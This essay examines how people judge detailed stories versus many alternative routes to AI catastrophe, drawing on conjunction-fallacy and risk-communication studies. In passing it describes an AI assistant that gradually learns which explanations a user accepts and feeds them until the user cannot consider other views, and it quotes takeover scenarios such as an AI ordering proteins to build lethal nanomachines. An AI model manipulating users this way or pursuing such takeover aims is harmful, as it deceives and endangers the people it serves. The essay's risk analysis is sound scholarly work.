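People who warn about cumulative risk eventually have to explain specifically how AI would cause a catastrophe. They can tell one detailed story, which is easy to picture but unlikely to happen as told. A list of many possible routes is more likely to include the right one but is harder for an audience to picture.

### One story or many routes

Suppose a speaker tells a story with ten steps, each of which has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely. Sotala calls such additions "burdensome details". A critic can also discredit the whole story by finding one implausible step.

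The alternative is to offer several routes to disaster, as Sotala does. If twenty independent routes each have a 2% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. That is three times the chance of the detailed story, even though each route is much less likely. But an audience that hears twenty brief descriptions may find none of them convincing.

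AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a list of this kind. Its "large impacts" argument is that AI will change society a great deal and that large changes tend to bring large risks. AI Impacts itself raises the objections that this is vague and that electricity also has an enormous impact, though nobody considers its producers an existential risk. It adds in a footnote that the ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios. If the twenty routes in the example always happened together, the chance of disaster would be 2%, not 33%.

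People also discuss dangers more when they are easy to tell stories about. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities says that the vivid thought experiments of Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that it isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

### Stories without science fiction

Some stories about AI catastrophe fail to persuade because they rely on abilities that sound like science fiction. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay from about 2022, quotes one in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins, persuades someone to mix the proteins, and uses them to build microscopic machines that kill everyone. In another, an AI finds a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it.

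Nintil tries to argue that AI is dangerous without assuming advanced nanotechnology, superhuman manipulation or an AI that repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter. It assumes only an AI that thinks fast, remembers everything and plans better than people, and concludes that this is dangerous enough. The principle is to use only the premises that the conclusion needs. If a listener thinks a premise has a 10% chance of being true and the argument works without it, dropping it can make the conclusion seem ten times as likely.

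The AI in Nintil's essay is still far more capable than a modest system. It can do any mental task that a living person can, a hundred times faster. The essay also assumes that safety research has failed and that the AI's goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable. War is a closer analogy for how modest capabilities could add up to catastrophe, because victory depends on a mix of numbers, weapons, morale, communications and supplies, and an army can win without being better in every respect.

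People who worry about superintelligence sometimes decline to describe how it would cause a catastrophe. They compare it to AlphaGo, a program that has beaten the best human players of the board game go. A person playing against AlphaGo can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. People who make this comparison expect a superintelligence to be just as hard to predict and just as sure to win. Nintil doubts this, because people know the laws of physics and can foresee much of what an AI would try.

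Anyone who says that many modest AI capabilities could add up to catastrophe has to explain more than someone who fears a superintelligence. Someone who fears a superintelligence can assume it would be strong enough to win, without explaining how. No modest capability is strong enough to justify that assumption, so an argument for cumulative risk has to show how the catastrophe could happen.

### Why gradual harm attracts less attention

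*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why people overlook harm that builds up through everyday use of AI. The first is salience, or how readily something attracts attention. People can imagine and describe a nuclear attack, while gradual harm may include no such event. On a smaller scale, a tester can show colleagues a dangerous chatbot answer more easily than a user's slow loss of confidence in their own judgement.

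It is also hard to work out what caused the harm. If someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. When the harm affects an institution, AI is only one influence among many.

Changes in people are also harder to measure than a chatbot's answers. Testers can check whether a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon, but researchers studying people have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If an assistant makes 90 people better off by one point on some scale and ten people worse off by nine points, the average change is zero.

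One example combines all three difficulties. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read any single reply would find nothing wrong. But over many conversations the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider any other view.

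Li and colleagues use "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use. They think it happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents. They most want to prevent people from concluding that a system is safe for long-term use because no answer in a sample was unacceptable.

They also caution that low visibility doesn't show that a harm exists, though it doesn't make a harm less important. Good advice also changes people's beliefs, and AI companions have reduced loneliness in the short term. In a four-week trial they describe, the kinds of chatbot use that researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so the trial can't show that the extra use caused those outcomes.

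Most of these examples concern one person's beliefs, relationships or privacy, and are far less serious than a catastrophe. Li and colleagues don't claim such harms are as severe as existential threats. Their argument is a good reason to study long-term use and explains why evidence of gradual harm might be slow to appear, but it gives no estimate of how much harm there is.

The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". Another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans.

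### How people judge chains and alternatives

A story with more details is less likely to be true, but people often judge it more likely. The rule it breaks is very simple. For any events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

because $A$ happens every time that $A$ and $B$ both happen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy.

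In April 1982, researchers asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although an earthquake in California is only one of many possible causes of such a flood.

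Experience with forecasting didn't prevent the mistake. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group was asked about the same suspension together with a plausible cause, a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a 0.47% chance, more than three times the first group's estimate.

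A further experiment suggests that the causal link accounts for much of the error. 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than just to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men.

These results should make people wary of stories like Kasirzadeh's account of 2040, in which every disaster has a plausible cause. Readers may well find the story more convincing than the general claim it illustrates, even though it must be less likely. However, Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that significantly fewer people made this mistake when they had a mild incentive to answer correctly. The rate fell sharply when people could consult one another, particularly in groups of three. A committee that discusses a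 scenario may therefore judge it better than someone who reads it alone.

*On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) describes experiments in which people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of events. They overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In both cases, their estimates stayed too close to the probability of the individual events.

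The effect matters both for arguments about AI that depend on a chain of steps and for those that depend on many alternative routes. Seven independent steps that each have a 90% chance of working will all work 48% of the time. Seven independent routes that each have a 10% chance will produce at least one success 52% of the time. These results are nearly the same, but someone whose estimates stay close to 90% and 10% will think the whole chain is far more likely to succeed than at least one of the routes. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios encourage this error, because they make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen "in many unlikely ways".

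Later studies have found similar errors. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, by Carlson and Yates, reports that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two events alone, apparently because they average the probabilities. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave participants more experience with the separate events. The participants' estimates for combinations then tracked the true values more closely, but were still too high.

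### When a list makes a danger seem smaller

Listing the routes to a danger can make it seem less likely, even if the speaker also gives the total probability. In one experiment by the psychologists Karmarkar and Kupor, everyone read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read that one species of flea caused all the infections. Others read that seven species each infected between 7% and 10% of people. The second group judged infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor found this "unlikelihood effect" in 13 experiments.

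Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed these data and found that most participants had answered near 58%. A minority who gave very low answers accounted for much of the effect. In a repeat of the experiment, 200 people also explained their answers. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no effect, while those who didn't showed a strong one. Some had averaged the seven figures, which gives about 8%, when they should have added them.

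This suggests that anyone who lists many routes to a catastrophe should state the total clearly and explain how the figures combine. But a total given alone can also have the wrong effect. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, tested this on the day before Thanksgiving 2020, during the Covid pandemic. The analysis covered 532 people who planned to share the holiday meal with others from outside their home.

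One group saw only a bar graph showing a 40% risk at a dinner for ten. Another saw the same result at the end of a series of pictures showing step by step how it followed from an infection rate of 4%. A third read a personal account by someone who had caught Covid at a holiday dinner, and a fourth saw the graph with part of that account.

Concern fell by about five points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw only the graph, but not in the other groups. The people who saw the graph had understood it, since their estimates of the risk went up. Fansher and colleagues think a surprisingly high total can seem implausible to people who don't know where it came from. The differences between the groups were gone about a month later, and there was no sign that any of the materials had changed people's plans.

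The 40% figure also shows how easy it is to get such totals wrong. It is ten times 4%, but if ten guests each have an independent 4% chance of being infected, the chance that at least one is infected is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%.

The problem is worse for AI because nobody knows the total. In these experiments, the researchers gave participants a figure they had fixed in advance. A speaker who lists twenty routes to an AI catastrophe has only rough guesses for each and little idea of how much they overlap. It is therefore more honest to give a range and show how it was reached than to give a precise total.

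### Gradual change and sudden change

People also respond less to a gradual trend than to one that seems to come in jumps. Grace Liu and colleagues showed this in experiments with 799 people (*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, 2025). Some saw continuous data, such as a town's average winter temperature. Others saw yes-or-no data reflecting the same trend, such as whether the local lake froze each winter.

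SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes an experiment about a fictional town with a tradition of skating on its lake. People who saw the town's temperatures rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who saw the lake's freezing record rated it at 7.5. In a later experiment, 73% of those who saw the freezing record thought the pattern had changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperatures.

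The title of the summary refers to the old story that a frog will stay in slowly heating water until it boils. According to Jedlička, Kasirzadeh uses the same metaphor for AI. The results suggest a way to present gradual harm from AI. For example, a yearly count of hospitals that took longer than a week to recover from a cyberattack may alarm people more than a slow rise in the average recovery time.

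Liu and colleagues think yes-or-no data make a trend look more serious by creating an "illusion" of sudden shifts. Even if every figure is accurate, people can come away believing that something changed suddenly in a particular year, which conflicts with the argument that no single moment was decisive. Showing both kinds of data would probably reduce this problem, but it might also make the trend look less serious.

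### Tests of messages about AI

Several experiments have tested messages about AI directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, while a control group read none.

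Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still thought more likely. Readers of these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms slightly lower in one experiment, but not in the next. Talk of sudden catastrophe therefore doesn't seem to reduce the public's other worries about AI. Safety researchers could still neglect gradual harm, as Li and colleagues fear, because they have limited time and choose what to test.

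Campaigners have looked for the messages most likely to make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

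Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Cumulative risk could therefore be easier to explain than a robot uprising, because most people have experienced some of its parts, such as online fraud, a power cut or a crowded hospital. But messages about inequality, which is central to Bales's argument, also did poorly in the test. It compared messages with one another and didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

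Success with one theme also wouldn't mean that people understood cumulative risk. Someone may support help for workers who lose their jobs to AI without believing that unemployment makes cyberattacks or disinformation more harmful. This interaction between harms is the hardest part to explain, and none of the 18 messages was designed to test it.

In a study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people read about dangers such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. All the accounts raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised slightly more than statistics did, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in the future, so a speaker can make a future danger vivid. But cumulative risk has many kinds of victim, and a story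 about one may hide the others.

None of these experiments compared a gradual AI catastrophe with a sudden one. A fair comparison would tell every participant the same death toll and stated probability, and vary only how the catastrophe came about. Some would read about a single attack, and others about a series of smaller harms. Researchers could then measure how likely and how worrying each group found the danger, and whether participants could explain it afterwards.

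Explaining a risk can also change it. Jedlička points to self-fulfilling prophecies, such as the belief that a healthy bank is about to fail, which can cause a run on it. He argues that Kasirzadeh's scenario leaves out how people interpret what is happening to them. A warning that institutions are losing the public's trust might lead a government to repair them, or it might reduce that trust further.

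### The objection from vagueness

A sceptic may argue that if people have worried about cumulative risk for years and still can't explain clearly how it would lead to catastrophe, the worry may have little substance. "Many small things add up" can be an excuse for not having a mechanism. When a critic shows that one route wouldn't work, someone making this argument can move on to another. The phrase would also fit cars, television or fast food, all of which do many kinds of harm without threatening civilisation.

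Jedlička makes a more specific version of this complaint. He thinks gradual scenarios extend present trends into the future with too little detail about the social mechanisms involved. He uses that term for recurring processes that connect a technology to its effects through people and institutions. For example, "AI will erode trust" describes only a trend. A description of the mechanism would include whose trust falls, what those people do differently as a result, and why nobody manages to reverse the decline.

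The experiments don't resolve this objection, because they could explain why a claim about many routes fails to persuade people whether the claim is true or false. They also give no reason to believe the detailed stories, since people tend to find those too convincing.

But a risk can be hard to grasp intuitively and still easy to state. The risk at a dinner for ten surprises most people, yet it can be written in one line of arithmetic. Spera's theorem about safe agents that become unsafe together is also clear. The sceptic is right to reject any version of cumulative risk that nobody can state this clearly, but clear versions may still exist, and each version needs its own assessment.

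### What a clear statement contains

A clear statement names the capabilities or harms involved, so that a critic can check whether each is real. It describes how one makes another worse. And it predicts a result that would be different if the parts didn't interact. Here is an example with invented numbers:

> AI is making three problems more common for our hospitals: cyberattacks, fake emergency messages, and breakdowns of AI software that many hospitals buy from the same supplier. A hospital needs about ten days to recover from a cyberattack alone. Fake messages add two days, because staff have to confirm every instruction by telephone. A breakdown at the supplier adds three, because neighbouring hospitals are affected too and can't take patients. These delays add up to 15 days, but if all three problems happen together, we predict that recovery will take an average of at least 20, because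 each problem ties up the staff needed to deal with the others. Our prediction is wrong if the average over the next 50 such cases is close to 15 days.

This is much less dramatic than a story about the end of civilisation, but it is easier to challenge with evidence. A critic could show that hospitals use several suppliers, that staff already ignore fake messages, or that hospitals have enough spare workers to handle all three problems. The prediction is also precise enough to test. If recovery times have a standard deviation of about ten days, the average over 50 cases would have a standard error of about 1.4 days, which is small enough to distinguish 15 days from 20.

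The statement doesn't rely on science fiction, and it lays out its reasoning step by step, like the pictures in the Thanksgiving experiment. It also leaves out most burdensome details, such as who carries out the attacks, in which year, and what the fake messages say, because the argument doesn't depend on them.

The claim about hospitals describes a serious problem but not a catastrophe. To argue that it could lead to one, a speaker has to add the missing steps and give each its own probability. They might put a 50% chance on the claim about hospitals, a 10% chance on a similar failure spreading through a whole country's essential services if that claim is true, and a 1% chance on such a failure leading to a permanent global collapse. The chance of a permanent collapse by this route would then be 0.05%. Other routes would add to that chance, as long as they didn't depend on the same events.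 A listener who thinks the 1% should be 10%, or one in a million, can dispute that step.
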